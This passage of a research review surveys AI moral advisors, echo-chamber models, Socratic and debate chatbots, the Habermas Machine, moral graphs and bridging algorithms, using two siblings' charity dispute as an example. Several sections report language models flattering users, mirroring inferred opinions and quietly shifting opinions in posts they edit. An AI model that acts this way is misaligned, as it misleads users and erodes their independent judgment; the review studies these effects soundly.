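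The real-world evidence is weaker. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of ChatGPT conversations from about 167,000 users and measured how varied the users' ideas about morality, politics and religion were. Variety fell over time among people who used GPT-4 but rose among those who used GPT-3.5. The trend in variety also turned downwards when new versions of the models arrived, as the hypothesis predicts. But when Qiu and colleagues followed the most active users across those dates, only two of six measures showed a statistically significant fall. They call the evidence early and don't know why the drops occurred.

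They argue that personalising AI merely replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones, but their formula suggests that the size of the chamber matters. For one person with a private advisor to become certain of a mistake, *a* × *b* alone has to exceed 1. Even if the advisor took the user entirely at their word, the user would have to trust it more than themselves. If 10,000 Catholics shared an advisor that learned from them, each would need to trust it far less for the same thing to happen. If utilitarians trained theirs the same way, the two communities could each become certain of a different mistake.

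Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Teacher Knows It Best*, modelled a population whose members listen to a sycophantic chatbot and to their neighbours, which together can hold everyone in a false belief. A few well-connected "teachers" who learn the truth and ignore social pressure can pull the population out of it. But the equations don't require the teachers to be right, so equally stubborn and well-connected people could also pull a community into an error.

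### One opinion or several camps

Most models with a single AI predict that people will become more alike. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to improve or draft social media posts while keeping the original meaning. The language models still shifted the opinions in the posts, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism.

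Tsirtsis and colleagues added such an editor to Friedkin and Johnsen's model, where it acts like an "invisible neighbor" with a fixed opinion, connected to everyone. In the simplest case, if people give their original opinion a weight of 0.3 and the AI moves each message a tenth of the way towards its own position, the population's average opinion shifts by almost twice the AI's initial effect. In simulations on a network of about 80,000 Twitter users, the shift was up to 8.9 times the initial effect. If Maya and Tom both let the same model polish their messages, each would see the other's views moved towards that model's position.

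*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on whether a population agrees on the right answer. In its version of DeGroot's model, people always reach a consensus about some fact, but a single AI that retrains quickly on everyone's beliefs can make that consensus less accurate, because it keeps learning from opinions it has already shaped. Several local AIs, each trained on people who know about a particular topic, reliably improve learning. Replacing them with one global AI makes people worse informed about at least one topic.

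That supports having more than one advisor, but a local AI in this model differs from an advisor with a chosen framework. A local AI trained on malaria researchers and another trained on hostel staff would each be useful to both siblings. A Catholic advisor that learned about malaria only from other Catholics wouldn't have that advantage.

In experiments with several participants, groups also tended to move towards agreement. In preliminary results from *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026), networks that mixed people with AI agents ended up less polarised than networks of people alone. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) describes work in which networks of AI agents reached a consensus, but split into groups when researchers gave the agents a confirmation bias.

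Groups can also move apart and become more alike at the same time. Two communities with different advisors might diverge on questions their frameworks answer differently, while members within each community become more alike and tendencies the advisors share make everyone more alike on other questions. A modest number of popular frameworks could therefore leave a society with less variety and sharper divisions than it has now. None of these models tests that directly, because none lets people choose between advisors with different moral frameworks.

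### Whether people choose AI that shares their views

People seem to choose like-minded AI, at least in politics. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 293 US adults chose between two fact-checking chatbots after seeing examples of the news outlets each one used, such as The Guardian or Fox News. Of the liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning chatbot, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. The paper also cites preliminary work in which Republicans on the social network X tended to ask Grok for fact-checks rather than the more neutral Perplexity.

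In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured 121 people's values with a questionnaire and showed them three advisors' answers to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare for a work presentation. The first advisor recommended the option that the person's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same option for reasons the person cared less about. The third used the person's values to argue for the opposite option.

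When participants chose which advisor to ask, they picked the third 40% of the time, about 8 to 10 percentage points more often than either of the others. So people may want an advisor that shares their values without wanting one that always confirms their decisions. If that holds more widely, Maya could prefer a Catholic advisor that tells her to ring her brother. But Park and colleagues inferred from the questionnaire which option fit each person's values, and some participants may have preferred the other one. They also didn't offer an advisor that disagreed about both the values and the decision, so the result can't show whether people would listen to an advisor from a rival tradition.

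The preference also weakened when participants imagined using the advisors for new tasks. The share who wanted no advisor rose from 12% for a consultation to 38% when the advisor would act on their behalf.

Like-minded advice can also reach people who never asked for it. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT adapted its answers to the politics it inferred from statements in a user's custom instructions and memory, even when the questions were about other topics. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) compared models' replies in debates with and without information about the user. The personalised replies were more open to the user's opinion in about 70% of cases, where 50% would mean no difference. Basic demographic details alone produced much of the effect. An advisor that Maya picked for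 its fixed Catholic principles could therefore gradually start to mirror her opinions as it learns about her.

### When a group becomes a moral camp

People who share a framework and mostly hear from each other may still take outsiders seriously, so these conditions alone don't make them a moral camp. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls a group an epistemic bubble if it leaves out relevant voices, perhaps by accident, and an echo chamber if its members have learned to distrust those voices.

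If Maya's advisor never mentions the malaria figures, she is in a bubble, and Tom can burst it by showing them to her. But if the advisor has told her that utilitarians hide behind numbers because they don't care about the people around them, Tom's figures will seem to prove the advisor right. Her group becomes a moral camp when its members discount a reason because of who gave it. They may even hear opposing views every day; Hohnen-Ford and colleagues note that social media often presents such views as objects of ridicule.

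Nguyen argues that exposure to other evidence can break up a bubble but may strengthen an echo chamber. In the opinion models, a bubble corresponds to a missing connection, and restoring it lets the averaging resume. In an echo chamber, the connection exists, but people ignore the opinions that come through it, as in Hegselmann and Krause's model, or move away from them.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) cites several experiments in which showing people opposing political content had no effect on polarisation or made it worse. Nguyen would predict this for echo chambers, but it is weak support because researchers have defined bubbles and echo chambers in so many ways that their findings are hard to compare (*Modeling the Movement of Beliefs*, 2025).

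He and colleagues' other experiment suggests that people's choice of chatbot hasn't yet produced echo chambers. They gave 412 people both political chatbots in turn. Trust in true headlines rose by 0.93 points on a five-point scale when a chatbot correctly confirmed them, and trust in false ones fell by 0.78 when it correctly rejected them. The chatbot's politics made little difference. The main exception was that chatbots participants saw as politically distant were less convincing about true headlines that were also distant from their politics. Most people preferred a chatbot from their own side but still believed much of what the other one told them. They also believed both chatbots when the chatbots were wrong, so this openness wasn't always good judgment. It is also easier to trust a rival chatbot about a headline than about right and wrong.

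Nguyen argues that careful reasoning doesn't protect people inside an echo chamber, because they check what they hear against sources they have learned to trust. Maya could conscientiously ask her advisor whether Tom's figures are sound and end up more suspicious of him. How an advisor explains other people's disagreement may therefore matter more than which framework it uses. Her advisor could recommend the hostel every time and still tell Maya that her brother's figures are correct and that he is trying to save children's lives.

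## Advisors that bring other moral views to the user

Even an advisor that speaks fairly of Maya's brother Tom tells her about his view only in passing. Some designs would go further, from questioning Maya's own answers to arguing Tom's case at length. These designs need only one user, so Maya could try them even if Tom didn't agree to take part.

### Questions instead of verdicts

Once users have chosen an advisor's values, they only have to ask questions and accept or reject the answers. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argues that such users won't learn to reason better, because they never have to work out how the answers follow from their values. They are also unlikely to change those values, especially if they think the system is reliable.

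The Socratic assistant, which Lara devised with Jan Deckers, questions the user's first answer instead of starting from a list of the user's values. It checks the facts, asks what the key words mean, looks for faulty logic and explains how the main ethical theories apply to the issue. It might also advise a user who has slept badly to decide later. The user then defends or revises the answer, and always makes the final decision.

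Suppose Maya says the £10,000 should go to the hostel because charity begins at home. The assistant asks what she means by "home". If she means her town, it might ask why the town boundary matters to a member of a worldwide Church. If she means people she can get to know, it might ask whether she would still choose the hostel if she never planned to visit. She may keep her answer, but she will understand her reason for it better. She will also be closer to seeing where she and Tom disagree, although the assistant never mentioned him.

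Lara later added virtual reality, which could put users in the position of another person, such as a mother at the hostel or in a malaria clinic. Users are meant only to understand what that person thinks and feels. Lara wants the assistant to be neutral, and making users feel sorry for the person would favour one set of values.

That neutrality is hard to achieve. If Maya justified one choice by everyone's happiness and another by respect for the individual, the assistant in the original design would ask her for a higher principle that reconciles the two. A value pluralist thinks there may not be one. The questions could therefore push her towards a tidy theory like Tom's, even though nobody programmed a theory into the assistant. Lara points out that requiring consistency, precision and sound facts rules out many moral positions but leaves several acceptable. This answers the worry that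 a neutral assistant would accept any view, but it doesn't show that requiring consistency is neutral.

Lara also admits that the process can be unpleasant. In Plato's dialogues, Euthyphro and Protagoras both put off the rest of their conversations with Socrates until another day. Lara concludes that the assistant will suit people who already share the Socratic belief in examining one's life, and they probably need it least. The case for the assistant is based on argument and experience with Socratic teaching rather than a trial. A trial would now be easy to run, because anyone can instruct a general-purpose chatbot to ask questions without giving opinions.

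### Pointing at the window

Landes and colleagues support the Socratic design, but they think the user's attitude matters more than whether the advisor phrases its advice as questions. In their example, a friend can tell you that it is raining, so that you rely on the friend, or point at the window, so that you see for yourself. An "authority machine" tells people what is right, while an "inspiration machine" prompts them to see it for themselves.

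The difference shows when people face a new case. Someone who has accepted on authority that it is wrong to steal from a friend may not know what to think about keeping a borrowed book. An unreliable guide can also help people look for themselves. In one of Landes and colleagues' examples, a man always jokes that his colleague has messed up her statistics, and one day the joke makes her realise that she really has. A chatbot that is sometimes wrong can be useful in the same way, as long as its user checks what it says.

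A question can imply a verdict, as when an advisor asks a diner whether they are *sure* they want the steak. Saying outright that steak is the right choice because it will bring the most pleasure might do more good, if it makes the diner notice how weak that reason is. The advisor therefore has to be credible enough that people consider its suggestions, but not so credible that they accept them without question. Landes and colleagues have no data on how to strike this balance. The prompts that Cheng, Lam and colleagues sorted suggest that many users want an authority.

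Landes and colleagues expect advisors with user-chosen values to encourage deference, because people trust their own values and may feel that they did the moral work when they set up the advisor. Maya may instead defer because she trusts the Church's judgment more than her own. Her advisor could still show her a passage from an encyclical and ask how she thinks it applies to the £10,000, so that she defers to the Church and not to the software.

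### Mentors from different traditions

In *AI Moral Enhancement*, Volkman and Gabriels (2023) argue that a neutral questioner is a poor imitation of Socrates, who had strong opinions. They believe people have improved their moral thinking mainly by arguing with others who hold definite positions, often through books. They propose "AI mentors", each trained on one wisdom tradition. One might draw on the Stoic Epictetus and another on Confucius, and a single tradition could have several rival mentors.

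The user raises a problem, and each mentor responds from its own standpoint. The mentors can then challenge one another and the user, who joins the discussion and makes the decision. Volkman and Gabriels compare the transcript to a book that the user co-writes and edits. Developers could build the system one mentor at a time.

If Maya asked about her father's treatment, the Catholic and utilitarian mentors would probably disagree much as the siblings' own advisors would. A Confucian mentor might ask what children owe a dying parent, and whether quarrelling at his bedside is itself a failure. The siblings' own advisors probably wouldn't raise that last question, though it might help both siblings.

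The evidence so far concerns only whether such mentors are possible. Volkman and Gabriels point to the chatbot trained on Daniel Dennett's works, and they leave the question of whether mentors would improve anyone to experiments. They would judge users as teachers judge philosophy students, by the clarity, cogency, depth and sensitivity of their arguments. Maya could improve a great deal by that standard without treating her brother any better.

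Volkman and Gabriels concede that so many competing perspectives may make moral improvement harder, but reply that making things harder is the philosopher's job. That reply is fairer for a seminar than for a family that has to decide within a week. A bigger problem is that mentors built on the same language model could share its tendencies despite having different names. Users could also ignore most of the mentors.

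### Arguing with a prepared opponent

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues have built a prototype, CONSIDER, that makes sure the user meets an opposing view. They designed it for "radical moral disagreements", such as those about abortion or war, where people's positions form part of their identity and there may be no principled middle ground. Many people avoid these arguments for fear of losing friends or damaging their reputation, and a chatbot lets them hear the other side without that risk.

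The aim comes from John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* that an opposing view may be right, partly right, or wrong but still useful for understanding why you hold your own. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues want users to become clearer about their values. They don't count moderation as success, because users can benefit in any of the ways Mill describes without moving closer to the other side.

Separate AI agents, all based on Meta's language model Llama-3, handle most of the work in five stages:

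1. The user picks a topic from a list and narrows it to something concrete, such as whether a particular action in a particular war was justified.
2. One agent asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly. It writes a summary, which the user confirms or corrects.
3. A second agent uses the summary to write a profile of an opponent. The profile includes the opponent's core values, the commitments they won't give up, the claims they would make and their main reason for rejecting the user's position.
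4. A third agent argues from this profile. It also asks questions, and tries to work out whether the disagreement is about facts or about values.
5. Other agents analyse the transcript. They show the user where the two sides agreed, disagreed or might have agreed, which moral concerns came up, and how much humility the user showed.

The third stage is the cleverest because writing the profile first gives the opponent a stable position. A chatbot that had to invent an opponent as it went along might gradually soften the opponent's views to suit the user, or simply state the opposite of whatever the user said.

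The humility score fits the aim less well, because someone can understand the opposing case perfectly and still reject it with complete confidence. Mill would not have objected to that, but it may lower that person's score.

The prototype also can't look anything up, and it is instructed to explore users' evidence without necessarily disputing it. If Maya gave a false figure for malaria deaths, the prototype might discuss the figure's implications without ever correcting it.

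Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER in February 2026, and Hohnen-Ford and colleagues drew a list of seven risks from their discussion.

| Risk | How it could arise | What the designers do or suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Users come to prefer arguing with software to arguing with people | Present the tool as practice for real conversations |
| Belief offloading | Users rely on the system to form and express their moral beliefs | Make users confirm or correct its summary |
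| Homogeneity of values | The opponents all reflect a narrow range of moral views | Suggest tests for bias and more varied training |
| Techno-solutionism | People treat a social and political problem as a technical one | Nothing specific |
| Entrenchment | The challenge feels like an attack and strengthens the user's original view | Leave the question to future research |
| Playing to win | Users treat the conversation as a contest | Have the agent ask reflective questions as well as argue |
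| Psychological harm | The argument distresses a vulnerable user | Suggest detecting distress and easing off |

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues have not yet run a study with ordinary users, so nobody knows whether CONSIDER makes people's values clearer or changes how they talk to others. Its opponent also represents a type of person rather than an individual, so Maya could become good at answering a typical utilitarian and still misjudge her brother, who may have reasons that no profile would include.

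### Chatbots that argue back

Researchers have tested simpler chatbots that argue against people's political views. *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,035 US adults. Most participants discussed the issue on which they held the most extreme view, out of four that included gun regulation and aid to Ukraine. One chatbot argued bluntly against their view, while another argued against it but also acknowledged their points and asked questions. A control group chatted about firefighters.

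When Hruschka and Appel combined the two experiments, both arguing chatbots left people with less extreme views than the control group, by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect was not significant in the first experiment alone. The chatbot's manner made no clear difference to people's views, but those who talked to the listening chatbot felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them than either of the other groups did. They were also more willing to talk to someone who disagreed with them than those who talked to the blunt chatbot.

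Hruschka and Appel took these measurements right after the conversation. They also found that people adopted the listening chatbot's open style while talking to it, but didn't keep it up when they later replied to another participant's opinion on a different topic. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes practising with a chatbot will improve conversations between people.

The change in views can last for at least a month. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, asked 811 US adults for their view on US support for Ukraine on a seven-point scale, then gave them up to six minutes with a chatbot. One version had instructions to move them to the midpoint, which was to keep support at its current level. The comparison version, which Walter calls neutral, had instructions to make people feel validated and more confident in their opinion. The first version brought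 people about 0.4 points closer to the middle than the second did, and the difference was still significant a month later. Most people in both groups didn't move at all, though.

In a second experiment, on immigration, Walter compared the chatbot with a page of arguments and with human persuaders, who could earn a dollar by changing their partner's mind. People ended up about equally close to the middle in all three groups. Those who talked to the chatbot enjoyed it most, but they gave no more money to someone with the opposite opinion than people in the other groups did. The human persuaders said they understood the other side less well afterwards, which lends some support to the worry about playing to win.

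Hohnen-Ford and colleagues object to counting it as success when users' views move towards the middle, since deference or fatigue can cause this as well as reflection. Designers who aim for such movement may mistake weaker conviction for better thinking.

Walter's results don't settle which of these happened. In the second experiment, people who said they had learned something new shifted their views more, which suggests reflection. But so did people who trusted the source, which is compatible with deference. Fatigue alone is a poor explanation for an effect that lasts a month, but deference could still explain it, since people can hold an opinion they took from someone else for much longer than that.

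Partisan persuasion can produce the same movement. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes an experiment in which a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale in about six minutes. These voters became more moderate on the scale, although the chatbot was meant to win them over to one side.

A position also isn't right just because it is in the middle. Hruschka and Appel accept this for some disputes, and would not want to moderate a debate in which one side's position is racist or sexist. Some disputes, such as the one about the siblings' father, have no middle position. A better test of Maya's advisor would be to have her write out Tom's case before and after using it, and let Tom or other utilitarians judge whether she got it right. This would show whether the advisor improved her understanding, even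 if her opinion stayed the same.

### When exposure backfires

A well-known experiment suggests that hearing the other side can deepen political divisions. In a study published in 2018, Christopher Bail and colleagues paid Democrats and Republicans who regularly used Twitter to spend a month following an automated account that reposted messages from politicians and commentators on the other side. Republicans became noticeably more conservative. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but the change was small enough to be due to chance.

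Later studies suggest that this reaction isn't typical. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock found no backlash in three large survey experiments where people read evidence against their views on topics such as gun control and the minimum wage. In a 2021 study, Ro'ee Levy offered Facebook users subscriptions to news outlets from the other political side. Reading these outlets made people less hostile to the opposing party but had no clear effect on their political opinions.

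These results may differ largely because participants encountered opposing views in different ways. Bail and colleagues' participants saw posts that people on the other side had written mainly for their own supporters, whereas a chatbot can respond to a user's actual reasons. But a chatbot can also respond badly. Hruschka and Appel's blunt version made people's views less extreme, yet it left them feeling colder towards their opponents than a chat about firefighters did. An advisor like that could bring Maya closer to Tom's opinion while making her like him less.

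### Comparing, switching and reviewing

Companies could give users some exposure to other views without building an opponent or a panel of mentors. An advisor could add a short note on how its advice would change under another framework. When Maya's advisor recommends the hostel, for example, it could explain why a utilitarian would probably choose the nets, and add that both frameworks could support the church-run clinics. Maya would then know why Tom disagrees and where they might agree.

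Walter's second experiment indirectly supports such notes, since a page of arguments moved people about as far as a conversation did. But the people who read that page reported understanding their opponents less well than before. The note should therefore explain what the other side cares about as well as list counterarguments, and someone who holds that view should check that the note doesn't caricature it.

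Making it easy to switch frameworks addresses Lang's complaint that a generic advisor never changes with its user. On its own, it will probably do little if Lara is right that people rarely revisit the values they set. Easy switching also helps users find excuses. If Maya's Catholic advisor tells her to ring Tom, she can keep switching until she finds a framework that lets her wait. The company could discourage this without locking her into one framework by keeping the first answer on the screen next to the new one.

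An advisor could also review the chosen values with the user every few months. It might list the advice the user ignored and the advice they followed but regretted, and ask whether the framework still suits them. Whoever picks the cases can steer the conclusion, so the user should be able to add some of their own. If reviews come too often, people will dismiss them without reading them.

None of the experiments above tested these features in a moral advisor. A company could test them fairly easily by giving the features to a random half of its users and then comparing how well each half can explain the views they reject.

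### Challenge the user didn't ask for

If a user chooses a Catholic advisor because she wants Catholic advice, and it keeps bringing up utilitarian arguments, the company seems to be replacing her choice with its own idea of how people should think. People who have committed to a religious tradition don't have to keep defending that commitment. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues acknowledge that CONSIDER rests on a liberal tradition of individual autonomy and open debate, and that it could do harm in communities with different ideas about disagreement and moral authority.

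One reply draws on Lara's account of autonomy, on which people govern themselves when they identify with their values after some reflection and have the self-control to act on them. A question that makes Maya think can therefore support her autonomy even if she would rather not hear it. Lara objects to influences that bypass people's reasoning by exploiting their biases, especially if software learns from their past behaviour which influences work. So the advisor could openly ask Maya whether she has considered the nets, but it shouldn't quietly show her malaria statistics when she is easiest to sway.

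The distinction between acceptable and unacceptable methods is sensible, but it doesn't establish when an advisor should stop challenging a user. A designer could use it to justify challenging anyone who hasn't reflected enough by the designer's standards, including Maya, who may have done her reflecting years ago.

What users want is also unclear. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* describes a study by the Collective Intelligence Project in which people said they wanted chatbots to challenge and correct them more. But in Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues' experiment, the sycophantic chatbot was the most popular choice. People may value being challenged in general and still dislike it when it happens.

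If so, the best time to ask users how much challenge they want is before they have a verdict to defend. Maya could tell her advisor on a calm day that she always wants to hear Tom's side, and she might be glad of it after their next quarrel. For users who express no preference, the short note about another framework is a reasonable default, because they can read it in ten seconds or turn it off.

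A user's preference should count for less when a decision binds someone else. Maya can reasonably turn off utilitarian arguments about what she gives from her own salary. If she turns them off while thinking about her father's treatment, she will hear them anyway from Tom at the hospital, with less time to consider them.

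## Tools for joint decisions between people who keep their own values

An advisor that argues Tom's case well can prepare Maya for the conversation at the hospital, but both siblings still have to take part in any decision that binds them. Several tools take in the views of everyone involved and produce a shared result, such as a statement, a ranking or a choice. These tools were mostly designed for public policy or for training AI models, and nobody has tested them on family decisions.

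### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the best-tested of these tools. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. It works like a mediator who visits each side in a separate room. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. The procedure has five steps:

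1. Each member of a small group, usually of five, privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the program treats these predictions as ballots in a ranked-choice election.
4. The members rank the most successful drafts themselves, then write criticisms of the winner.
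5. The program uses the criticisms to produce revised drafts in the same way. The members rank these too, and choose between the original winner and the revised one.

In 75 of the groups, an extra participant acted as a human mediator and wrote a rival statement. These mediators had some training and were promised a bonus if the group preferred their statement. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators were amateurs, so a professional might have done better.

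People's opinions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a group that splits four to one scores 60 points (80% minus 20%). The average score rose by about 8 points, and in the first set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In a group of five, one person switching from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the average gain is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions showed no change. But opinions also converged when a human mediator's statement won, so the method of mediation may matter more than the software.

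The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. On average, the minority made up 29% of a group, and its opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Participants' opinions still shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

When 200 people chosen to represent the UK population used the machine, there was some evidence that groups moved in the same direction on five of nine topics, including prisons and asylum, but they didn't move at all on Brexit. That is a bad sign for disputes that touch people's identity, such as the siblings' dispute about their father. Participants gave their opinions only just before and just after the discussions, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted.

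### What a shared statement settles

Maya and Tom could both endorse the statement "The money should help people in severe need, through an organisation that can show what it achieves" and still disagree about where to send the money. The statement gives them a better starting point but no decision, because it only describes what they have in common. If they both endorsed a statement that named the church-run clinics, they would have reached the same verdict for different reasons. Tessler and colleagues accept that people may endorse a statement because it seems to result from a fair process, even if it doesn't quite match their own view.

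The problem could get worse with more people. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that a machine built to win approval from a large group might produce short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in stages. They also worry that the model may predict votes less accurately for some people, such as those who write in non-standard English, and propose letting people see and correct the predictions. It is unclear whether people keep to an agreement they reached without meeting. Siblings who never discuss the gift face to face may miss a chance to rebuild trust.

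An AI summary made without the predicted election can do worse. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) asked models to summarise 1,000 opinions on each of two questions. Every model was worse at representing people who considered their own opinion a minority view than at representing everyone else. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) adds that such summaries can depend on the order in which the model reads the opinions.

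Other critics object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an argument by Volpe that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be steered towards consensus. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes the alternative of producing several statements that together represent a group's range of views. That would suit a parish of 200 people better than two siblings, because the siblings already have one statement each.

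People can also prepare with an AI and then talk without it. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants reflected privately with an AI before a group discussion. The distance between the most extreme opinions in their groups then shrank by 0.56, compared with 0.45 and 0.37 in the two comparison conditions. Overall, people's opinions didn't shift further in the AI condition than in the others, so the AI probably wasn't steering them. Maya and Tom could do the same tonight by each spending an hour with their own advisor and then talking by phone.

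### Sending the advisors instead

Siblings with less time might let their advisors hold the discussion for them. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents do this for their users. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It can then join discussions while the user is away, write an opinion on their behalf, propose group statements and rank everybody's proposals. Users can correct anything their agent has written.

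The agents' opinions were more alike when they wrote from their notes alone than when they first interviewed the user about the topic (0.745 against 0.649 on a scale of similarity in meaning). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents the site hosted ever revised an opinion, so an agent that misrepresents its user will probably keep doing so. Low and colleagues also found a trade-off between statements that the agents recognised as their own and statements specific enough to act on.

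Language models may also be poor stand-ins for people in deliberation. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reviews 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI agents on topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents were as respectful and as careful to give reasons as people are, but their initial views were only about a third as varied. People's views moved closer together during deliberation, while the agents' views moved further apart. Giving the agents different personas didn't fix this.

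A much smaller study suggests the same thing. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) includes a class of 20 people who discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring. People with and without job-hunting experience began with views that were far apart, but they nearly closed the gap. In two of the three simulations of the class, the gap narrowed only about a third as much.

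Flechtner would judge a deliberation by whether people come to share an understanding of how reasons lead to choices, even if they still choose differently. Maya and Tom would share this understanding if each could explain why the other's values favour the other's charity. A joint statement by their advisors can't give them that understanding unless they read how the advisors reached it. The statement also wouldn't bind them, since Maya could later reject it.

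### The moral graph

The Habermas Machine looks for wording that people with different values can accept. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) instead ask people to compare the values themselves, in order to decide which ones to train a chatbot on. They tried the process with 500 Americans and three questions, including one from an imagined Christian girl who is considering an abortion.

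A chatbot interviews each participant about what matters in answering the question. If someone replies with a slogan, the chatbot asks about a choice they have made and what they paid attention to at the time. It turns the answers into a "values card" with a title and a short list of things to attend to. A program then merges cards that describe the same value.

Next, the language model GPT-4 writes stories in which someone moves from one value to another, and participants say whether that person became wiser. The new value counts as wiser if it clarifies what really mattered about the old one, or balances that value with something else that matters. If most participants agree that the person became wiser, an arrow runs from the old card to the new one for that type of situation. The cards and arrows make up the moral graph.

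Klingefjord and colleagues find the winning values with PageRank, the method Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that many arrows point to. If people judge honesty with tact wiser than plain honesty, and a third value wiser than honesty with tact, both judgments raise the third value's score.

The result had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle, in which the arrows led back to where they started. Of the participants, 89.1% felt that the process represented them well. Klingefjord and colleagues also showed participants their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% thought its position was fair. This is impressive for a question about abortion, but the participants were agreeing on how a chatbot should talk to the girl, which is easier than agreeing on whether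 abortion is wrong. GPT-4 had also written the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, which may explain some of the agreement.

The process can reduce a participant's claim about what is true for everyone to a preference about her own chatbot. This happened in one published interview, where a Christian participant received a card that instructed the chatbot to help users follow their religious beliefs. She rejected it because she thinks other religions are false, and helping a Muslim follow Islam would violate her own faith. The chatbot replied that the card concerned only her personal values, and asked whether it was right for her own conversations. She said yes, "but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting it. Maya might have the same objection.

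For the siblings, one card might be about looking for people a giver can stand by, and another about looking for the greatest need a giver can relieve. A third might be about starting with the greatest need and then looking for local people who can meet it. If Maya and Tom both judge the third wiser than their own, they have moved towards the same framework, at least for gifts of this kind. None of the other tools here is designed to bring people's frameworks closer together. Their agreement could outlast a change in drug prices because it concerns what to look for in a charity, but nobody has checked whether participants still held the values they had judged wiser a month later.

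In some conflicts, no value balances the competing ones. Klingefjord and colleagues expect these conflicts to appear as cycles in the graph, and suggest either settling them by another method, such as a vote, or giving people separate models.

### Bridging algorithms

A bridging algorithm looks for proposals that appeal to people who usually disagree. The best-known example decides which corrections appear under misleading posts on the social network X, in a system called Community Notes. Volunteers rate how helpful each proposed note is, and the program fits their ratings with this formula:

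predicted rating = μ + user term + note term + user factor × note factor

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, and the user term is higher for people who rate generously. The program works out a scale based on who tends to like the same notes, and the user and note factors are the positions of each person and note on that scale. The product of the two factors is positive when a person and a note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The note term measures the remaining approval, which shared leanings can't explain. X displays a note only if this term is high enough.

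Suppose 90 utilitarians and 10 Catholics rate two proposals, nets and clinics, on a scale from 0 to 1 to decide how to use a £10,000 gift. The utilitarians rate the nets 1, the Catholics rate them 0, and everyone rates the clinics 0.8. The user factor is 1 for every utilitarian and −1 for every Catholic, μ is 0.5, and all the user terms are 0.

| Proposal | Average rating | Note term | Note factor |
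|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Clinics | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |

The nets have the higher average rating because there are more utilitarians. The formula attributes this lead entirely to the raters' leanings (0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1 for a utilitarian, and 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0 for a Catholic), so the clinics have the higher note term. In practice, the program has to estimate all these numbers together, and several sets of numbers can fit the same ratings. Its designers therefore penalized large note terms more heavily than large factors, so that the program attributes ratings to leanings where possible.

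Because of this caution, many good notes never appear. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading posts about the US election that had accurate notes. In 74% of cases, X had not shown the note to all users. A proposal can also win broad approval by being vague. Klingefjord and colleagues cite an earlier project that used bridging to choose rules for a chatbot, in which one popular principle was that the chatbot should always do the right thing. They also object that bridging finds "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge", because a new moral insight rarely appeals to all sides.

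Two siblings can't use the formula on their own, because it needs many ratings to separate a proposal's quality from its raters' leanings. But a company with thousands of Catholic and utilitarian users could use it to find charities that both groups rate highly, and the users' AI advisors could suggest these first. Both groups would then approve of the same charities for different reasons. This agreement would end if either group stopped approving, and the company couldn't tell from the ratings why it had.

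### Voting with moral profiles

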